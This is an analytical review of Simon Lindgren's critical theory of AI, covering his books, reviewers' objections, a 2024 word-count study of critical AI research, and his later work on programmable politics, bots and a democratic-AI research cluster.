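The chapter on the ideology behind AI concerns the beliefs that drive its development. Christensen highlights the belief that history moves upward through invention and the related belief that society must adapt to AI now that it is here. Lindgren objects that this thinking makes the decisions of particular companies look like facts of nature, so nobody thinks to oppose them. He also writes of AI that myths "animate it as magic". But a belief can serve the industry and still be true. Christensen thought that language models probably would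 change the future for many people. Showing who profits from a forecast gives a reason to check it, but checking it requires other evidence.

Lindgren uses "ideology within AI" to mean the values that enter the systems themselves. Companies advertise their products as disruptive, but he finds them conservative and writes that the industry "has always tended to serve existing power relations". The claim is easy to believe for hiring or policing, where a program that learns from past decisions will often repeat them. "Always" is harder to defend, even when softened by "tended", and seems at odds with Lindgren's own studies of activists who used Twitter against governments.

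Lindgren goes further when he draws on Yarden Katz's book *Artificial Whiteness*, which describes AI as a technology that serves white supremacy. In the handbook, Abeba Birhane and Zeerak Talat describe how Māori speakers in New Zealand built speech recognition for their endangered language. In ten days, 2,500 people contributed 310 hours of recordings, and the resulting model was 86 percent accurate. So the technique can serve people whom colonisers tried to silence, which counts against a strong version of Katz's thesis. But the case fits Lindgren's assemblage rather well, because the outcome depended on who collected the data and why.

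"Social machines" takes up the proposal from 2020 that AI systems are actors. Lindgren writes that people and AI are parts of a larger "machinery", society. Two contributors to his handbook, Kaisla Kajava and Nitin Sawhney, would rather drop the words "agency" and "autonomy" from discussions of AI, because they distract from the people who build and use it. This criticism applies to Lindgren less than it might seem, because he and Holmström had insisted that human intentions and values are built into AI, which makes it dependent on people. But if AI is dependent on people, the phrase "equal terms" is misleading, since a door-closer or a bot cannot answer for what it does, as its maker can.

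The chapter on work covers the labour AI depends on and the labour it reorganises. Badly paid workers in the global South label images to train recognition programs. Delivery and taxi platforms split jobs into separate tasks, which weakens rights that labour movements had won. Lindgren calls the system "algorithmically driven digital capitalism".

"AI subjects" examines what all this does to a person's sense of self. Christensen explains Lindgren's answer using the French Marxist Louis Althusser's idea of "interpellation". In Althusser's example, a policeman shouts "Hey, you there!" in the street, and the person who turns round has accepted the role of someone the law may address. An app does something similar when it greets a driver as a "partner" with a rating of 4.6. It gives the driver a name and a rank, and the driver will probably start to worry about the rank.

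The title of the final chapter reverses the engineers' phrase "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks an automated system's decisions. Lindgren takes his proposal for a better arrangement from Habermas's discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free discussion. He concludes that the morality behind an AI system must rest on "the practical participation of those that are affected".

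### Why fairness is too small a question

In its description of *Critical Theory of AI*, the publisher calls ethics, responsibility and fairness "important issues", but warns against approaching them from an "AI first" perspective, which means starting with the system and asking how to make it behave well. Lindgren wants to start with power instead, and he uses platform work to illustrate the difference.

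Suppose a delivery company uses an algorithm to assign orders, and an auditor finds that women get fewer well-paid orders than men. Engineers adjust the algorithm until the difference disappears. The system is now fair by a common measure, but couriers of both sexes still wait unpaid between orders, lose work when their ratings fall, and have no say over the rates. Such an audit compares couriers with one another, so it cannot detect poor conditions that they all share.

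The other two words have similar limits. Responsibility usually means finding the person who must answer when something goes wrong, but here the software is working as the company wants. A code of ethics can tell designers to respect couriers, but it lets the designers decide what respect requires. Lindgren would ask why the company may set the terms alone, who gains from treating a job as a string of tasks, and why this came to look like progress.

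This is persuasive as a diagnosis but less so as a guide to action, because the woman who gets worse trips has a complaint that somebody can fix this month, and she may not want to wait for the economy to change. Not everyone who works on fairness thinks so narrowly, either. In the handbook, Anaïs Rességuier defends dignity, fairness and privacy as lasting ideals, and wants to pursue them by closely examining the unequal conditions in which people live. A fairness researcher who took that advice would soon ask about pay and bargaining power too.

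### Reviewers and the problem of Habermas

Christensen called *Critical Theory of AI* "a very good book" and praised the writing, but had two related objections. The first was that Lindgren uses "ideology" in two senses. Sometimes it means, as in Foucault, the values that circulate along with knowledge and power, which nobody stands outside. Elsewhere it has the older Marxist meaning of false consciousness, in which people are deceived about their own situation but could in principle see through it. Lindgren does not present the two senses as conflicting. Christensen also found it odd that a study built on Foucault and other post-structuralists should end with Habermas, who criticised them for giving up on reason. Habermas expects free discussion to lead towards a shared truth, while the post-structuralists deny that any such neutral reason exists.

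Lindgren had already given something like a reply in *Data Theory*, where he defended using theories for what they can do and cared little about applying them "correctly". That works when the theories explain different parts of a problem, but not when they lead to opposite answers. If the couriers discussed the rating system freely and voted to keep it, a follower of Habermas would have good grounds to accept the result. A follower of Foucault would suspect that years of being rated had taught them to want ratings, and would say the same about any later vote. Lindgren's remedy depends on telling real agreement from agreement that power has produced, which his main theorists doubt anyone can do. Christensen called these faults "blemishes", but the second is more serious because it affects the only remedy he reports from the book.

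Other published opinions are more favourable but less useful, because publishers leave objections out of their publicity. The publicity for *Critical Theory of AI* quotes *The Weekend Australian*, whose reviewer found it "almost implausibly engrossing", and a review in *Technology, Architecture & Design* that admired how Lindgren drew on 150 years of theory. The *Weekend Australian* reviewer also took the book as an argument for stricter "ethical and legal regulation", which suggests that readers can easily miss its case against framing AI in terms of ethics. Pieter Verdegem, one of the endorsers, had written a chapter for the handbook. Rudolph, who had no such connection, named *Critical Theory of AI* as one of his three favourite shorter critiques of AI.

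### Superintelligence and AI safety

The main subjects of *Critical Theory of AI* are surveillance, discrimination, work and the power of technology companies. None of its chapter titles refers to superintelligence, existential risk or AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control. Neither the publisher's description nor Christensen mentions these topics.

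The 2020 article cites two works from that literature but discusses neither. Lindgren and Holmström list Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example of researchers starting to address the "real-life quandaries" of AI. They also cite *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, to support a remark about user studies and evaluations of existing systems. Irving and Askell were proposing more unusual experiments, in which people play the part of future AI systems and debate each other, to find out whether human judges can pick the honest side.

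These works do not establish that Lindgren shares the view, held by some critics of AI, that talk of distant dangers is a distraction. The closest statement in Rudolph's account of the handbook is a complaint by Kendra Albert and Maggie Delano that much research on AI ethics dwells on "hypothetical or abstract potential harms" and neglects the effects on particular groups. This is their judgement rather than Lindgren's, and it concerns ethics research.

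Lindgren's framework would need additions to deal with loss of control. It is designed to show who gains power over whom through AI, whereas a system that escaped its owners' control would threaten them along with everyone else. The 2020 article contains a possible starting point, a remark by Michel Callon and John Law that nonhumans "push action in unexpected directions". Lindgren and Holmström used it to describe what happens when people delegate ordinary tasks to machines.

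## Research and public positions on AI since 2024

After the handbook was published, Lindgren used the computational methods of *Data Theory* to examine critical AI studies, the field it covers. *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research* (Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren, 2024) examines how much the field discusses class and capitalism. Petter Ericson is a computing researcher at Umeå, and Roel Dobbe studies the safety of automated systems at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. All three consider the Marxist strain of critical theory crucial for understanding AI. They took their criteria for "critical" research, which include the critique of political economy, from Fuchs.

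### From 1,212 records to 95 articles

In June 2023 the three searched Scopus, a large database of academic literature, for titles, abstracts and keywords that combined a term for AI, machine learning or data science with a critical one, such as "feminism", "racism", "decolonial", "Marx" or "capitalism". The phrase "critical AI studies" was enough by itself. The search returned 1,212 records. Ericson did most of the sorting, in random order, and removed articles that only used AI as a tool or treated it as a purely technical matter. That left 380 articles, although the paper later gives the figure as 389. The researchers were able to download 309 and dropped nine that were mainly in other languages, which left 300 articles containing about 2.6 million words.

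They then used doc2vec, which extends Word2vec from single words to whole articles, and a second program sorted the articles into six clusters by similarity of wording. They settled on six by trial and error, because it gave a readable plot that seemed to explain something. To identify each cluster's topic, they read its list of common words. Two clusters dealt with gender, and two leaned towards ethics, law and policy. The remaining two, which together contained 95 articles, became the subsample. One was about labour, capital and workers. The other was about surveillance, power and subjectivity, and they included it because of its ties to Shoshana Zuboff's work on "surveillance capitalism".

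They trained Word2vec on these 95 articles and looked up the words closest to "class", "classes", "capital" and "capitalism". These were mostly standard Marxist terms, such as "surplus", "commodity", "accumulation" and "struggle". They also counted words in the subsample and in the other 205 articles. The table gives some of the averages that Ericson and colleagues report and shows whether each word was in their search query.

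| Word or part of a word | Uses per article, inside | Uses per article, outside | In the query? |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 22.91 | 6.28 | Only within "capitalis" |
| capitalism, capitalist | 16.05 | 3.71 | Yes |
| Marx | 5.73 | 1.89 | Yes |
| class | 1.22 | 0.72 | No |
| coloni | 8.25 | 2.52 | Only within "decolonial" |
| gender | 5.60 | 12.69 | No |
| patriarch | 0.55 | 1.24 | No |
| bias | 3.14 | 14.26 | No |
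| fairness | 1.19 | 6.01 | No |

The authors concluded that a "discursive rift" divides the field. Marxist terms appear mostly in one group of articles, while terms for gender, race and colonialism have spread more widely. They suggested that scholars of capitalism may avoid the word "bias" because it makes deep injustices sound like computer faults.

### What the word counts can support

The authors admit that their method is somewhat circular, because their search terms influence what they find. They respond that they asked only how much and how critical scholars write about capitalism, not whether they do. But proportions depend on search terms too. A query that includes "capitalism" but not "labour" or "worker" will find articles about capitalism and miss some about labour. The authors name class among the concepts behind their search, but their printed query does not include the word.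 A study of warehouse workers under algorithmic management would have entered the sample only if its title, abstract or keywords also included a term such as "capitalism" or "racism".

The clusters make the reasoning circular in a second way. Doc2vec grouped the articles by their wording, and the authors picked the groups with the most talk of capital and surveillance, then found "capital" more often in those groups. They acknowledge that a difference is no surprise but find its size striking. But the size also depends on where the program draws the borders between clusters. They report that repeated runs gave fairly stable clusters, with some articles near the borders changing places, but they give no word counts for those runs. Having people sort the articles by subject before counting the words would have been a stronger test.

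Some of the figures fit the conclusion badly. The stem "coloni" is more than three times as common inside the subsample as outside, so colonialism follows the same pattern as capitalism, not gender. "Class" is much less concentrated, with about 116 uses inside the subsample and 148 outside it, based on multiplying the averages by the number of articles. The large figure for "capital" includes every "capitalism" and "capitalist", because the authors counted parts of words. Without those, the averages are about 6.9 and 2.6. The 95 articles are also nearly a third of the sample, a large share for a subject that the authors fear will remain on the "peripheries".

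They also write that "patriarch" is more common inside the subsample and ask why, but their table shows the opposite. If the table is right, the word follows the same pattern as "gender" and needs no special explanation.

The figures for "bias" and "fairness" are more interesting, since neither word was in the query. The authors' interpretation also agrees with *Critical Theory of AI*, in which Lindgren had argued that fairness is too small a question. But the counts include both people who use a word and people who attack it. When the authors looked more closely at the cluster they had considered the least critical, they found many articles that mentioned "responsible AI" in order to criticise it. Another of their examples, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, has both "algorithmic fairness" and "structural injustice" in its title.

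The Word2vec results are weak evidence of a rift because the analysis started from Marxist words, in articles chosen largely for their Marxist words, and so was likely to find more of them. Showing a rift would have required a second model trained on the other 205 articles, to compare the words that surround "capital" in each set. The paper also reports a Scopus search for work on AI in the social sciences and humanities, in which 330 of 49,254 records, or 0.7 percent, mentioned Marx or capitalism. It gives no such figure for feminism or racism, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.7 percent is unusually low.

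The best evidence for a division comes from the authors' own reading of the titles and abstracts, in which they found two broad kinds of article. In one, researchers work on AI and add ideas about race, gender or colonialism. In the other, scholars start from Marxist theory and apply it to AI. The authors warn that the first kind may lose its critical force when the main aim is to improve a technology, and that the second may lack evidence and practical use.

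This makes their recommendation harder to follow. They want analyses of class and capitalism to become part of mainstream AI research, where, by their own account, critique tends to soften. They do not explain how Marxists would keep their own critique from softening there. The study by Ericson and colleagues has had little visible influence so far. In April 2026, its Delft University record showed one citation and 262 downloads.

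### "Poor functioning" and concentrated power

In its conclusion, the article says that corporate marketing hides the "poor functioning" of generative AI systems while companies experiment on the whole of society. "Poor functioning" is a less accurate general description of these systems now than it was when the journal accepted the article in February 2024.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a good measure for a study of class and labour. The index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time managed 2.5 percent, so "poor" was still accurate for this kind of work twenty months after the article was accepted. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent at high effort, against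 about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By this measure, the best model still falls short on most projects, but "poor functioning" no longer describes a system that at least matches a professional on about two in five.

The claim about power does not depend on that phrase. Ericson and colleagues argue that a small number of mainly American companies control AI research and development, and that this further concentrates wealth and power. Such companies could dominate the market with bad products or good ones. If anything, better systems strengthen the argument, because a machine that does a designer's job gives its owner more bargaining power over designers than one that only appears to. The article calls for more Marxist analysis, which is partly about machines that replace workers and is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is mostly hype. But the claim about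 power needs its own evidence about who owns the chips, data centres and models, and for this the article cites other critics and gives no figures.

### Risk, safety and regulation

In the same conclusion, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren write that generative models bring "a whole new set of societal risks" because nobody really understands how they work or fail. Many AI safety researchers start from the same premise and ask whether people could lose control of such a system, whereas Lindgren and his co-authors are concerned with harm to individuals, marginalised groups, public information and democratic institutions.

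Dobbe links Lindgren directly to a kind of safety research that differs from work on superintelligence. Dobbe's field, system safety, grew out of the study of accidents in complex automated systems. Its investigators examine managers, rules and training as well as the machine, which is close to Lindgren's view of AI as an assemblage. System safety also offers a practical way to work out which part of an assemblage failed, which Lindgren's theory lacks. One could extend it to loss of control, since a company that cannot stop its own software has failed in organisation as well as engineering.

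The article notes that many countries are preparing laws to limit the excessive use of AI and the harm it may do, but it does not propose or endorse a particular law. It also discusses Dan McQuillan's book *Resisting AI* (2022), which treats the whole AI project as tainted and regards slowing, hindering or sabotaging it as legitimate. The article distinguishes this approach from critical AI studies in general, which also looks for other ways to develop and use AI. It also expresses a hope of influencing mainstream AI research, which would make little sense alongside a belief that all such research should stop.

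Lindgren has also published work on these questions as an editor. The *Journal of Digital Social Research* published Mike Zajko's "Autocompleting Inequality", which discusses large language models and the "alignment problem" of getting AI systems to do what people want. Zajko's title links alignment to inequality, and a sociologist might well begin by asking which people the systems should obey. The journal also published a special issue on generative AI in 2024. In its introduction, McKelvey and colleagues (2024) treat a leak by beta-testers of an OpenAI product as resistance to the company's publicity. Lindgren's editorial choices show which topics he considers worth discussing, but not whether he agrees with the contributors' conclusions.

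### Programmable politics and the trouble with bots

Most of Lindgren's own work on AI in these years concerns politics on digital platforms. He leads a project with Anne Kaun, a professor of media and communication, which is funded by the Swedish Research Council, according to Södertörn University's *Programmable Politics*. The two study how automation affects political discussion and how civil society organisations try to influence automation, according to Umeå University's *Programmable Politics*. The work on civil society organisations partly makes up for the handbook's thin coverage of activism.

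Lindgren and Kaun set out the idea of programmable politics in the journal *Media, Culture & Society* in 2024. They distinguish it from digital politics, in which people use the internet as a new channel for campaigning and debate. In programmable politics, software also helps determine whose messages spread, and automated accounts take part in the debate. Platform owners exert control by writing the algorithms, and users do so by learning to exploit them.

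Lindgren and Kaun's best example is Blockout 2024, a campaign from the spring of that year. Users of TikTok and Instagram circulated lists of influencers who had not taken a position on the war in Gaza, and urged others to unfollow and block them. Earlier hashtag campaigns had tried to attract attention to a cause, but these activists tried to deprive influencers of the attention they earn money from, which required some understanding of how the platforms work. Lindgren and Kaun do not show that any influencer lost income, but the case illustrates the change in tactics.

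They are less careful elsewhere. In discussing the British riots of 2024, they first report an argument that bots helped spread a false story about the Southport attacker, then a few lines later treat the bots' significant role as established. They also cite Lindgren's 2013 work for the claim that Twitter made it harder for governments to ignore protesters during the Arab Spring, although he had conceded in his Libyan study from that year that activist tweets do not by themselves show any effect on society.

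*What's in a bot?* (Sigurdh and Lindgren, 2025) examines what counts as a bot, which researchers must decide before they can measure what bots do. Sigurdh and Lindgren compared academic publications from Scopus with discussions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. They looked at the words around each use of "bot" and used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. Technical fields tended to define bots by what they do, while social scientists were more interested in how bots and people become entangled. Henrik Sigurdh is a doctoral student at DIGSUM, and his dissertation is about how public debate constructs "bots", according to Umeå University (*Henrik Sigurdh*).

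Sigurdh and Lindgren concluded that experts work in separate silos, much as Lindgren and his co-authors had the year before. The design is better this time because the groups being compared, disciplines and websites, were not derived from the word counts. Some of the contrast may still come from the setting, since someone asking for help with broken code will naturally write about what the code does.

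Sigurdh and Lindgren point out that the definition of a bot matters for regulation. A law that defined bots as automated accounts would cover a harmless service that posts train delays. If it covered only accounts that deceive people, officials would have to judge intentions. Two studies with different definitions can also find very different numbers of bots in the same election.

### Towards 2030

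Lindgren has continued to write for both theorists and computational researchers. Umeå University lists a chapter by him in the *Handbook of Progressive Politics* (2025) and an article with Felicia Lundstedt, another doctoral student in his research group, in the *Journal of Computational Social Science* (2026). The handbook deals with some of the same questions as his work with Kaun. In its introduction, *Contexts, actors, and contentious issues in progressive politics*, Mattoni (2025) discusses how datafication and "non-human actors" affect progressive movements. The article with Lundstedt is in a journal for the computational researchers whom Lindgren had criticised in 2019 for neglecting theory.

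His largest current commitment is a research cluster that began in September 2025 and runs until August 2030. According to Umeå University's *AI, Power and Politics*, WASP-HS funds the cluster and DIGSUM coordinates it. The University of Gothenburg's *AI, Power and Politics* lists Gothenburg, Stockholm University and the Institute for Futures Studies as partners. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *AI, power and politics*, Lindgren is principal investigator at Umeå and the political scientist Eva Erman is principal investigator at the institute.

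The researchers will study how AI affects public debate and disinformation, whether government by AI can be legitimate and accountable, and how power over AI is shifting among states and companies. Studying these shifts in power could make up for the handbook's neglect of China and would test the claim that AI mainly serves American capital. The cluster's stated aims are to strengthen "democratic resilience" and help shape "the future of democratic AI". These aims assume that people can make AI democratic, which the handbook's harsher contributors might dispute. The researchers will also need to say which institutions and rules would make it democratic, which Lindgren left open when he called for those affected to participate.
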